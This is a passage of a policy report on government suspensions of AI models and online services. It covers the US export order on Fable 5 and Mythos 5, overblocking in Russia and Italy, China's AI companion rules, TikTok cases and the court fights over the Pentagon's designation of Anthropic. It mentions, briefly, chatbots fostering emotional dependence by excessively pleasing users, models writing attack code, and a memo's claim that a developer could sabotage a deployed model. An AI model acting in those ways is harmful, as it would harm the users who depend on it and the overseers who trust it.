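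There may be little time for such repairs. Five months after Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, an American AI developer reported that Zhipu's latest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks at a comparable level. The chairmen do not name the developer, which may compete with Zhipu. The US standards agency NIST has made the weaker claim that the Zhipu model is the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber work. If the developer's comparison is right, holding back Mythos Preview gave defenders only about five months before anyone could download a similar model.

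### Openness as protection against withdrawal

Copies outside the developer's control make a recall ineffective, but they also protect lawful users from a recall that is unjustified or politically motivated. Businesses around the world lost access to Fable 5 within hours because of a decision in Washington. A business running an open-weight model on its own servers would have kept access to it, whatever the developer or its government decided.

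This protection matters to users of Chinese models too. According to the House chairmen, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, and some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. IANS notes that a business can keep using a model it has downloaded even if the developer changes the terms for newer versions. This weakens the chairmen's case that Chinese models create lasting dependence, at least for companies content with the version they have.

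Most companies, however, will eventually want a newer version. A model downloaded in 2025 will not gain its successors' abilities, and its developer may stop fixing its faults. A company that rents servers can also lose access if its cloud host drops the model. Unlike customers of a hosted model such as Fable 5, though, it can look for another host.

In July 2026, after Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K3, the White House and Congress were considering proposals to ban or severely restrict such models, and most of Silicon Valley opposed the proposals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* (2026). A ban could stop American companies from publishing weights and deter law-abiding businesses from using Chinese models, but Chinese developers could still publish new ones, and people who had already downloaded Kimi K3 would keep their copies.

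The case for publishing a model's weights is strongest when misuse would do limited harm, because recalling such a model may do more harm to its users than it prevents. The case is weaker for a model that could help with a major attack. A government that wrongly suspends a hosted model can restore access later, as the United States did with Fable 5, but a developer that publishes dangerous weights cannot get them back.

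## Harm to people and services that were not the target

Suspending a service can harm people who had nothing to do with the reason for it. A network block can take down unrelated websites. Users can lose something they rely on, and businesses' software can stop working. A decision in one country can also affect people in another.

### Unrelated websites

Network blocks often cut off the wrong websites because thousands of sites can share one IP address. A cloud company may also reassign a blocked address to a new customer, whose sites can then be cut off too.

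#### Russia and Telegram

In April 2018, Russia's communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, began enforcing a court ban on Telegram, which had refused to give the security services access to encrypted messages. Roskomnadzor first told internet providers to block only Telegram's own addresses, according to Meduza (2018), an independent Russian news site. Telegram switched to addresses in Amazon's and Google's clouds, so Roskomnadzor blocked large ranges of those addresses too.

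Meduza reported that one entry on the blocklist, 35.192.0.0/12, covered more than a million Google addresses. Roskomnadzor could block the whole range without knowing which of those addresses Telegram was using. An address of this type has 32 binary digits, and "/12" extends the block to every address with the same first 12. The other 20 digits can take any value, which gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, addresses.

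By 17 April, the day after enforcement began, Russia's Telegram blocklist held almost 16 million addresses. It grew to almost 18 million by 26 April and disrupted hundreds of unrelated online services, according to The Moscow Times' *Amazon, Google Still Uncooperative in Telegram Ban, Says Russian Regulator* (2018). The address counts do not show how many people lost a service, since some addresses may have been unused.

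The reported failures included online cinema bookings and a dentist's scanning equipment. Roskomnadzor denied that its blocks had caused them, and Meduza could not verify each case (*The damage done*, 2018). Given the timing, many were probably connected to the blocks. Meanwhile, Telegram still worked for many Russians.

#### Italy's Piracy Shield

Piracy Shield is an Italian system for stopping illegal streams of football matches and other live events. Rightsholders report an address or domain name to the communications regulator, AGCOM, and internet providers must block it within 30 minutes.

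On Saturday 19 October 2024 the system blocked drive.usercontent.google.com, the host name people use to download files from Google Drive. The block was in place by 6:56 pm (Techdirt, 2024). TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield Crisis Erupts as AGCOM Board Member Slams Huge Toll* attributes the mistake to the sports streaming company DAZN.

All Italian users lost Google Drive for three hours, according to CCIA Europe's *Italian Piracy Shield and Copyright Law Amendments* (2025). Twelve hours after the block, 13.5 per cent of users still could not reach Drive's IP address, and 3 per cent still had a DNS block. CCIA Europe is an industry group that represents Google, among others, and campaigns against such blocking systems.

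Google Drive failed because Google sends all users' files from the same host name. A block on that host name, even if aimed at a single file, would stop all downloads.

The Drive block drew attention because millions of people use the service. Smaller sites can stay blocked for months without their owners noticing. AGCOM does not publish its blocklist, but *90th Minute*, by Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, reconstructs it from a leaked copy checked against official lookup tools. In June 2025 the list contained 10,918 IP addresses and 18,849 domain names.

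Those entries also completely cut off 6,712 other domains, according to APNIC's summary of the research, *An Italian case study* (2025). About 90 per cent of these domains went down only because their web server was on a blocked IP address. The researchers confirmed that more than 500 of the affected websites had nothing to do with streaming. The true number is probably higher, since they could classify only active sites.

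AGCOM's blocks have almost no time limit, which makes the damage worse. A pirate may stop using an IP address within days, and the hosting company may then rent it to a car mechanic. Italian customers cannot open the mechanic's website because the address is still blocked.

The researchers want AGCOM to block domain names first, set time limits on blocks and publish the blocklist. Time limits would help the mechanic. Blocking domain names first would not have prevented the block on Google Drive, because the mistaken entry was a domain name.

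Blocking by IP address can cause less damage than this. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) examined five up-to-date IP blocklists and found that they affected few unrelated sites, because many of the listed addresses hosted only one domain. Overblocking therefore depends on how carefully a blocklist's maintainers choose addresses and how quickly they remove old ones.

If a regulator tried to block an AI provider that kept moving between cloud hosts, it could cut off those hosts' other customers, as Roskomnadzor did when it tried to block Telegram. This problem does not arise if the provider obeys the order.

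### AI companions in China

In July 2026, millions of Chinese users lost access to chatbot characters they had created or talked to, in some cases for years. The change followed new rules on AI services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. Five government departments issued the rules on 10 April, and the rules took effect on 15 July.

#### What the rules required

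The rules do not ban AI companions for adults. They forbid companies to offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18, and they require a guardian's consent before a child under 14 uses other services of this kind. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out the main duties towards users of all ages:

- A company must not induce emotional dependence by excessively pleasing users in ways that damage their real relationships.
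- It must remind users how long they have been talking after every two hours of continuous use.
- It must step in when a user shows signs of suicidal intent, and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
- It must assess the service's safety before launch, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

The rules exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools, unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. The rules also encourage companies to develop companionship services for older people, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation.

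#### What the companies removed

The three big companies all kept their main chatbots running. Tencent removed the companion service from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June, two weeks before the rules took effect. ByteDance and Alibaba went further and withdrew custom agents (chatbots with a fixed personality or task) from Doubao and Qwen.

*Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the agents ByteDance and Alibaba removed included tutors and work assistants as well as romantic partners. Some of these tools were therefore outside the scope of the rules. This resembles overblocking, except that the companies themselves made the removals too broad.

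Fear of fines is unlikely to explain such a broad withdrawal. The fine for a serious breach is normally at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or twice that if the breach harms someone's life or health. Regulators can also order a company to stop the service, which would matter more to ByteDance.

The work of complying is a better explanation. Doubao already had more than 8 million agents in May 2024, many of them made by users. ByteDance would have had to check them against standards the government had not yet published in detail. People in the industry told the business news outlet Yicai (2026) that this many agents could not meet the review requirements. ByteDance still let users create characters in Maoxiang, a dedicated character app.

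The companies may also have wanted to save money. According to an analysis cited by Wallstreetcn (2026), a financial news site, casual conversations with such characters use a lot of computing power and earn little. Doubao's notice gave "product function adjustments" as the reason and did not mention the rules.

#### What users lost

The companies had 96 days between the publication of the rules and the date they took effect, but they gave their users much less notice. Doubao announced the withdrawal 12 days in advance. Alibaba gave users of Qwen's humanlike agents six days before it switched them off on 10 July.

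Users could save their conversations by taking screenshots or exporting text. Qwen closed access to old conversations on 15 July, while Doubao kept them available until 15 October. ByteDance invited users to move their characters to Maoxiang, but many doubted that the characters would behave the same way.

Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes how two women experienced the change. One, a 24-year-old student, had talked to a character from a video game for more than five hours a day. She said it had pulled her out of a "spiral of self-doubt" and compared losing it to a break-up.

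The other had based an agent on her former boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She became addicted to the conversations, which made it harder for her to move on. After the shutdown she paid for a replacement on another platform, but it never felt the same.

The second case shows why the government was worried about dependence. Suddenly losing the agent did not end the user's dependence, since she went looking for another one. Other users did the same. Several smaller chatbot services reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qwen and began checking identity documents, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026).

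ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) reports that some people uninstalled the apps in protest and others urged users to phone the authorities. Such accounts come from the users who were most upset. Doubao had 382 million monthly users by June 2026, and nobody has published how many of them had an agent they cared about.

### Businesses that build on a model

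A company's software usually requests a model by name through the API. After the provider withdraws that model, the server returns an error instead of an answer. The consequences depend on how well the company prepared.

Well-designed software detects that a request has failed and sends it to another model. Less robust software may keep repeating the request, show customers an error message, or save an empty answer that a later step treats as valid. An AI agent may stop halfway through a job, for example after cancelling a customer's old booking but before making the new one.

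#### What a fallback model can replace

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, Notion kept its AI assistants running on the older Opus 4.8.

An older model can usually summarise a document or answer a routine question about as well as the suspended one, but it may struggle with harder work. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Fable 5 completed 16.1 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance work, to a professional standard. That was about twice as many as Opus 4.8. A business switching from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 would therefore have lost about half of its model's capability on such projects, but much less if it mainly used the model to draft emails.

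Even an equally capable replacement may not work in the same software without changes. Programmers tailor their instructions to the way a particular model behaves, and another model may return its answers in a format that the software cannot read. A company that has trained its own version of a model usually loses that version too when the original is suspended.

Many search tools use a model to turn documents into lists of numbers, then compare those lists to find similar documents. Lists from two different models cannot be compared, so a company that loses the model has to process its whole archive again with another one.

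The fallback model also has to remain available under the order, as Opus 4.8 did in June. If a government suspended all of a provider's models, customers would need a contract with another provider, which might not have enough computing power if thousands of them switched on the same day.

#### Notice and exemptions

For most businesses, a few days with a weaker model would be a nuisance. A hospital or an emergency call centre would have to choose between risking a dangerous mistake with an untested replacement and returning to manual work, for which it may no longer have enough staff. Advance notice of a suspension gives it time to test the replacement and bring in more people.

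An exemption lets an organisation keep using a suspended model. The US Commerce Department let approved organisations return to Mythos 5, but only after two weeks without it. With a list prepared in advance, the department could have exempted them on the first day.

The exemption would have to cover the hospital's software supplier too, since many hospitals use AI through one. The exemption should exclude any chatbot the hospital offers to the public, because anyone could use the chatbot to reach the suspended model.

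### Effects in other countries

#### Europe after the Italian order

Italy's order against ChatGPT covered only Italy, but it quickly led regulators elsewhere in Europe to act. Data protection authorities raised similar concerns and opened their own investigations, according to Freshfields' *Italian ban on AI chatbot lifted*. On 13 April 2023, two weeks after the order, the European Data Protection Board set up a joint task force on ChatGPT. Spain's authority announced an investigation the same day.

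The Italian order was only one of the causes. Canada's privacy commissioner, for example, opened an investigation on 4 April after receiving a complaint. No other European authority suspended ChatGPT.

The task force published preliminary findings in May 2024. It concluded that warning users about wrong answers was not enough to satisfy the GDPR's accuracy rule, and that a company could not excuse a breach by saying compliance was technically impossible. It left the final decisions to national authorities.

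The order also benefited people outside Italy, who did not lose access to ChatGPT. OpenAI offered everyone in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland its new form for opting out of having their data used for training, whether or not they used ChatGPT.

#### Europe after the US order

In June 2026, a European business could not have kept access to Fable 5 by obeying European law, and its own regulator had no power to restore that access.

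The order soon led to debate about what it meant for Europe, including an analysis by Afek Shamir in AI Frontiers, a commentary site connected to the Center for AI Safety. The EU nevertheless joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure AI supply chains, at around the same time. That decision may have been in preparation long before June, so it is weak evidence of how European governments regarded the order, though it suggests they still wanted to work with Washington.

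A European company that fears another shutdown may keep a second provider ready or switch to an open-weight model. If many companies chose open-weight models, the American order would have made future suspensions less effective.

### What careful drafting can prevent

| Harm | What the authority can do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks on unrelated websites | Order the provider to stop first, check any network blocklist for shared hosts and give each entry an end date | Some overblocking if the provider keeps changing hosts |
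| Loss of users' records | Require the provider to keep old conversations available for download | Loss of the service itself |
| Failure of other companies' software | Leave older models running and exempt critical services | Weaker results and the cost of switching |
| Loss of access abroad | Limit the order to the authority's own country, if the danger allows it | A wider shutdown if the provider cannot separate its users |

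The loss of saved conversations is the easiest to prevent, because they are ordinary text that users can read without running the model. Even an authority that considers a model too dangerous to leave online can let people download their past conversations. An order under privacy law needs to exempt these downloads explicitly, because the GDPR treats storing and sending personal data as processing.

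Regulators can also do some checks before an emergency. AGCOM could have kept a list of host names, such as Google Drive's, that nobody may block without a review. Looking up a name on that list takes seconds, so it could be done even within Piracy Shield's 30-minute deadline.

If an order requires a service to stop the same day, users have no time to adjust, however carefully the order is drafted. A business needs days or weeks to test a new model, and someone who talks to a chatbot every evening will miss it. An authority can reduce this harm by giving notice, but if it fears an attack, notice also gives attackers more time. It could limit the model to known customers during the notice period, which would give a hospital time to adjust, but the person who talks to the chatbot would still lose access immediately.

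## Whether suspensions survive in court

People harmed by a suspension can ask a court to end it, but the ruling may not determine whether the service runs. In January 2025, the US Supreme Court upheld a law against TikTok that the government then chose not to enforce. That April, France's highest administrative court ruled against a TikTok block that the government had lifted ten months earlier.

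### The US TikTok law

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act became law on 24 April 2024. It gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, 270 days to sell the app's American business. If ByteDance did not sell, any company that distributed, updated or hosted TikTok in the United States from 19 January 2025 risked a penalty of up to $5,000 for each user. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the largest possible penalty was about $850 billion.

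TikTok sued in May 2024, arguing that the law violated free speech. A federal appeals court ruled against it in December, and a week later refused to put the law on hold while TikTok appealed to the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court heard the case on 10 January 2025 and upheld the law unanimously on 17 January, two days before the deadline. The justices accepted that Congress had good reason to stop China from collecting data on so many Americans. They did not rely on Congress's other concern, that China could secretly influence what Americans saw on the app.

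The courts ruled in time because Congress had given almost nine months' notice, but the ruling had little effect on whether Americans could use TikTok.

TikTok shut down its service for American users late on 18 January. Joe Biden's outgoing administration had said it would leave enforcement of the ban to the incoming president, Donald Trump, but TikTok said its suppliers needed firmer assurances. Service resumed around midday on 19 January, after about 14 hours, when Trump promised to postpone the ban.

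On 20 January Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. The law allowed only one extension, of up to 90 days, and only if the parties had signed binding agreements for a sale. No such agreements existed, and Trump did not use the extension. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their American app stores until 13 February, when they had letters from Attorney General Pam Bondi assuring them that the Justice Department would not penalise them.

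Trump postponed enforcement four more times, the last time until 23 January 2026. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under the law, so app stores faced little risk while the president wanted TikTok to stay.

On 22 January 2026 a new joint venture took over TikTok's American business. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each took 15 per cent, and ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just under the law's limit. ByteDance licensed its recommendation algorithm to the venture. The law forbids ByteDance and the venture from cooperating to run that algorithm. Critics therefore doubted that the deal complied, but Trump had already declared that it did.

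The law probably helped bring about TikTok's change of ownership, which came a year late. The ban itself kept Americans off the app for 14 hours and blocked new downloads for nearly four weeks.

### France's block of TikTok in New Caledonia

In mid-May 2024 the French government blocked TikTok in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, during deadly riots over a change to voting rules. It believed rioters were using the app to spread calls for violence. The territory's public telecoms operator carried out the block, which lasted until 29 May.

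Civil liberties groups and residents asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, for an urgent order suspending the block. On 23 May a judge refused because they had not shown that the block was doing them serious and immediate harm. People in New Caledonia could still use other social networks and news media.

The full case continued after TikTok had returned, and on 1 April 2025 the court annulled the prime minister's decision. French emergency law expressly allows the government to block online services that promote terrorism, which was not the ground for this block. The court held that in exceptional circumstances a prime minister may nevertheless block a social network without a specific law, if the block meets three conditions:

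- It is indispensable for dealing with particularly serious events.
- No less harmful measure is technically available straight away.
- It lasts only as long as the government needs to find such a measure and put it in place.

The court accepted that the riots were serious enough. But the prime minister had blocked all of TikTok with no fixed end date, for as long as the unrest lasted. He had not made the block conditional on the lack of a narrower measure, such as having TikTok remove calls for violence or switch off certain functions.

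The ruling could not restore the two weeks of access that users lost, but it limits what a French government can do next time. The government can still impose an immediate and complete block, as long as it does so to gain time to prepare a narrower measure. The American order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have failed this test because it had no end date.

### The export order that no court reviewed

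The Commerce Department lifted its order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after 18 days, before any judge ruled on it. Whether the order was lawful still matters, because the department could send the same kind of letter to another AI company.

#### What the letter relied on

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, identifies the two provisions that the letter cited:

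- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules on exports, allows Commerce to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

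The regulation is a poor match for the order, which covered foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but it finds no precedent for using that concern to impose a worldwide licence requirement.

#### Whether remote use is an export

Both provisions apply only if Anthropic was exporting something. According to Rozenshtein, the weights are the part of a model that best fits export law, because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on the weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees but not ordinary users.

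Commerce therefore had to treat the whole model as the controlled item and access to it as the export. According to Mayer Brown, it had never done either before. The regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not say which items the two models were required for.

For a user in Paris, Commerce would then have to show that Anthropic sent the technology abroad. For a French user in Chicago, it would have to show that Anthropic "released" technology or source code to a foreigner, which also counts as an export. In both cases the user types a question and receives an answer, without seeing the weights, the model's design or its source code.

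Commerce's earlier statements suggest that this is not enough. As the Harvard Law Review essay points out, the department explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the underlying technology, and that potential access alone does not count. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it also said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026, and companies had long relied on them. Commerce can change its interpretation, but the opinions make it hard to argue that the rules had always covered chatbots.

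In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control foreigners' remote access to restricted American technology. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat it as a sign that existing law does not give Commerce that power. The bill is weaker evidence than the department's own opinions, since Congress sometimes passes a law to remove doubt about a power that already exists.

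#### The government's best reply

Commerce could argue that access can transfer a model's abilities even if the weights never move. A foreign company could use distillation to copy some of those abilities into its own model. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese AI companies do this to its models, so it would be awkward for Anthropic to dismiss the risk.

The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing a chatbot's answers to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. A skilled programmer can reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, though this is slow and difficult. The regulations nevertheless exclude object code from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answer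 one.

The government has a better argument if it focuses on the model's answers, because this avoids the difficulty about the weights. When a model writes working attack code for someone abroad, that person receives the code, and Rozenshtein suggests that such an answer might itself be controlled technology.

It would not easily justify the order Commerce issued, though. That order prevented a user in Paris from getting cooking recipes as well as attack code. To defend such a broad ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers, which Anthropic and the administration disputed. The letter also listed the models as the controlled items, without reference to particular kinds of answer.

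According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Anthropic also had a defence under an exception for software that is already widely available to the public. This defence looks less promising, because if customers never receive the model, the company can hardly have published it to them.

Other legal routes also had problems. Commerce might have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the Trump administration had abandoned a Biden-era rule that would have created a category for model weights. Sanctions law already covers some cloud services, but it does not let the government restrict "informational materials", which could include a chatbot's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could use a holding category for newly controlled items and publish a technical threshold there, so that all developers would know which models were covered.

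The case against the order looks stronger than the case for it, particularly for foreigners living in the United States. Even so, a challenge might not have been easy to win. Judges tend to defer to the government on national security, and the 2018 Act exempts export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger would have had to show that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

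#### Legion's lawsuit

The only known challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, California, which had built its drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. The company sued on 23 June, 11 days after the order, and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked the court to annul the order and said it would seek an injunction while the case was pending.

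Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order exceeded the government's powers under export law (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). It also claimed that the model and its answers were informational materials.

On 30 June Commerce withdrew the licence requirement, and Legion dropped its case after access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms the outcome. The firm represented Legion, so its criticism of the order may not be impartial.

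If Legion had continued, the government would probably have argued that the case was moot, meaning nothing remained for the court to decide. The D.C. Circuit (2007), the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted that argument in a dispute between the arms company U.S. Ordnance and the State Department. The department had changed its position during the appeal, and the judges saw no reasonable expectation that it would do the same thing again to the company. They also set aside the lower court's decision, which left neither side with a precedent.

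Legion could have argued that the case should continue because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had kept the right to bring the licence requirement back. American courts can decide a dispute that is over if it ended too quickly to be litigated and is likely to recur between the same parties. But Legion was a small company that had its tools back, so it had little reason to pay to argue the point. No judge has therefore ruled on whether using an AI model over the internet is an export.

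### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The Pentagon's action against Anthropic earlier in 2026 was a ban on military purchasing, not a suspension of a public service. It is relevant because courts examined whether the government's stated reason was the real one, which they never did with the export order.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic would not drop its limits on using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

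He relied on two statutes, and challenges under them go to different courts. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Urgent request | Granted on 26 March | Refused on 8 April |
| Ruling on legality | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September |

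#### The ruling against the government

In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She relied largely on the government's own documents. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo dated 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth had announced the measures. In it, the Pentagon complained that Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

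Other evidence counted against the Pentagon. On 24 February Hegseth had threatened to use a different law to declare Anthropic essential to national security. On 4 March the official who wrote the memo emailed Anthropic's chief executive about a new contract and said "we are very close here". Lin thought neither step made sense if the Pentagon really feared sabotage.

The memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military operation. The government did not contradict Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. By the end of the case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hidden. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust the company.

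The government said it would have reached the same view if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because Anthropic's limits had applied for two years, during which the Pentagon gave it a top-secret clearance, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair hearing and had shown no urgency that would excuse this. The statute requires the Pentagon to consider less intrusive measures, and there was no sign that it had. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his powers, and her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

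Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the military to buy from another supplier, but it does less to explain why Hegseth tried to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

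#### The ruling for the government

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result by two votes to one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) sets out the reasoning, though CCIA, a technology industry group, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The second statute defines a supply-chain risk partly as the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product to "deny" its use. Anthropic argued that this meant hostile acts. The majority read "manipulate" as skilfully controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow it. Neither requires a bad motive, so Anthropic's reasons for acting did not matter.

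Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for saboteurs who act by deception and that the majority's reading would make a supplier a security risk for openly enforcing its contract. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different meaning.

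The other two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, had signalled their view at the May hearing. Both stressed how unpredictable AI models are, and Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). That concern would apply to any AI company's model, as the government conceded in California.

The different statutes explain only part of the disagreement between the courts. Anthropic also made constitutional claims in both cases, and the D.C. Circuit rejected them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The D.C. Circuit was much more willing than Lin to accept the Pentagon's judgement on security. A provider that believed a suspension was a punishment could therefore win or lose depending on which court heard the case.

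#### What the rulings changed

After the first rulings in the spring, Anthropic could not work for the Pentagon, but other federal agencies could use its models. Defence contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, MeriTalk reported. Lin's August ruling did not get Anthropic back into Pentagon contracts, because the designation under the other statute remained in force. Since the Pentagon had used two laws, its ban would last if either designation survived.

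Both cases may still be open. Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that the government was expected to appeal Lin's decision. In the other case, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October for a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request had become public by early December.

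### Why courts arrive late

| Measure | How long it lasted | First ruling on an urgent request | Ruling on legality |
|---|---|---|---|
| US TikTok law | About 14 hours offline | About 5 weeks before the deadline (refused) | 2 days before the deadline (Supreme Court) |
| TikTok block in New Caledonia | About 2 weeks | After about a week | 10 months after the block ended |
| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 days | None | None |
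| Supply-chain designation, California case | 23 days before the judge blocked it | After 23 days | After 177 days |
| Supply-chain designation, Washington case | Still in force | After 36 days | After 206 days |

Lin acted quickly, but Anthropic still waited 17 days after filing its case to get an injunction. If it had sued over the export order on Monday 15 June and waited as long, it would have had a ruling on 2 July, the day after Fable 5 came back.

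Some courts move faster. In Brazil, a panel of judges reviewed the block of X within three days, although the panel included the judge who had ordered it. An American judge can also pause a suspension order within days, before hearing the full argument. But a judge who knows only that the government fears a cyberattack has good reason to wait for the government's evidence before pausing the order.

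That evidence may be slow to appear. Anthropic received the Pentagon's supporting documents only after it had sued. In the export case, outsiders still did not know by the end of June what analysis the letter was based on. A claim that the government acted for an improper reason depends on internal memos and emails, so it takes longer to prove than a claim that a statute does not apply.

To get an urgent ruling, a claimant usually also has to show serious harm that a later victory could not repair. The people who challenged the New Caledonia block failed to show this. In Washington, the court accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm but still ruled against it, Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military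 supplies of AI during an active conflict. A provider that had lost only its newest model and could still sell its older ones would find it even harder to persuade such a court.

### Suing or settling

This makes negotiation attractive to a provider facing a short suspension. Anthropic got its models back in 18 days by talking to the government. Even a successful lawsuit might have taken as long, and the government could then have appealed. Suing would also have meant fighting the officials whose agreement Anthropic needed, while it was already in court with the Pentagon.

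When Legion sued, Anthropic did not join the lawsuit and said it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. A customer's lawsuit can pressure a government while the provider stays on good terms with it. But the customer knows less about the dispute than the provider does, and its case is likely to end when the provider reaches a deal.

Anthropic's settlement included promises about future models that the export order had not covered, and it left the government's legal theory untested. If Commerce sends another letter, Anthropic will face the same legal uncertainty, and the department will know that the company complied last time.

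Companies have sued when a measure had no likely end. Anthropic estimated that the Pentagon's measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and it sued within a week of the formal designation. TikTok sued over a law that threatened its entire American business, and had months to do so. In Italy, OpenAI accepted the suspension of ChatGPT but went to court over the later fine. A ruling that cancels a fine still saves the company money a year later, when it is too late to restore weeks of lost service.

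A government can rely on a doubtful legal power for a few weeks with little risk of a judgment against it. It may even obtain promises that it had no power to order. The risk grows if the suspension continues, because the provider has more to gain from a ruling and the court has time to reach one.

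## Writing an emergency power over frontier AI

In June 2026, the United States relied on a doubtful reading of export law to act against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A law granting an emergency power over frontier AI would make such a reading unnecessary. The EU's AI Act already contains such a power. Two bills in the US Congress and a draft by Anthropic would create American versions, but they differ on how much evidence the government needs and whether a judge must see it before the government acts.

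### What the texts provide

#### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026, a year after the Act's duties for such models took effect.

A provider that ignores the Commission's request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, but in an urgent case the Commission can act first and hear the provider afterwards. The two sides can also negotiate, and if the provider of one of the most capable models offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

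Article 93 of the EU AI Act does not define how dangerous a model must be to justify withdrawal, or limit how long a withdrawal can last. This gives the Commission wide discretion but also gives a provider much to dispute in the EU courts.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill grew out of a longer discussion draft. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities helped persuade Trahan to support that draft.

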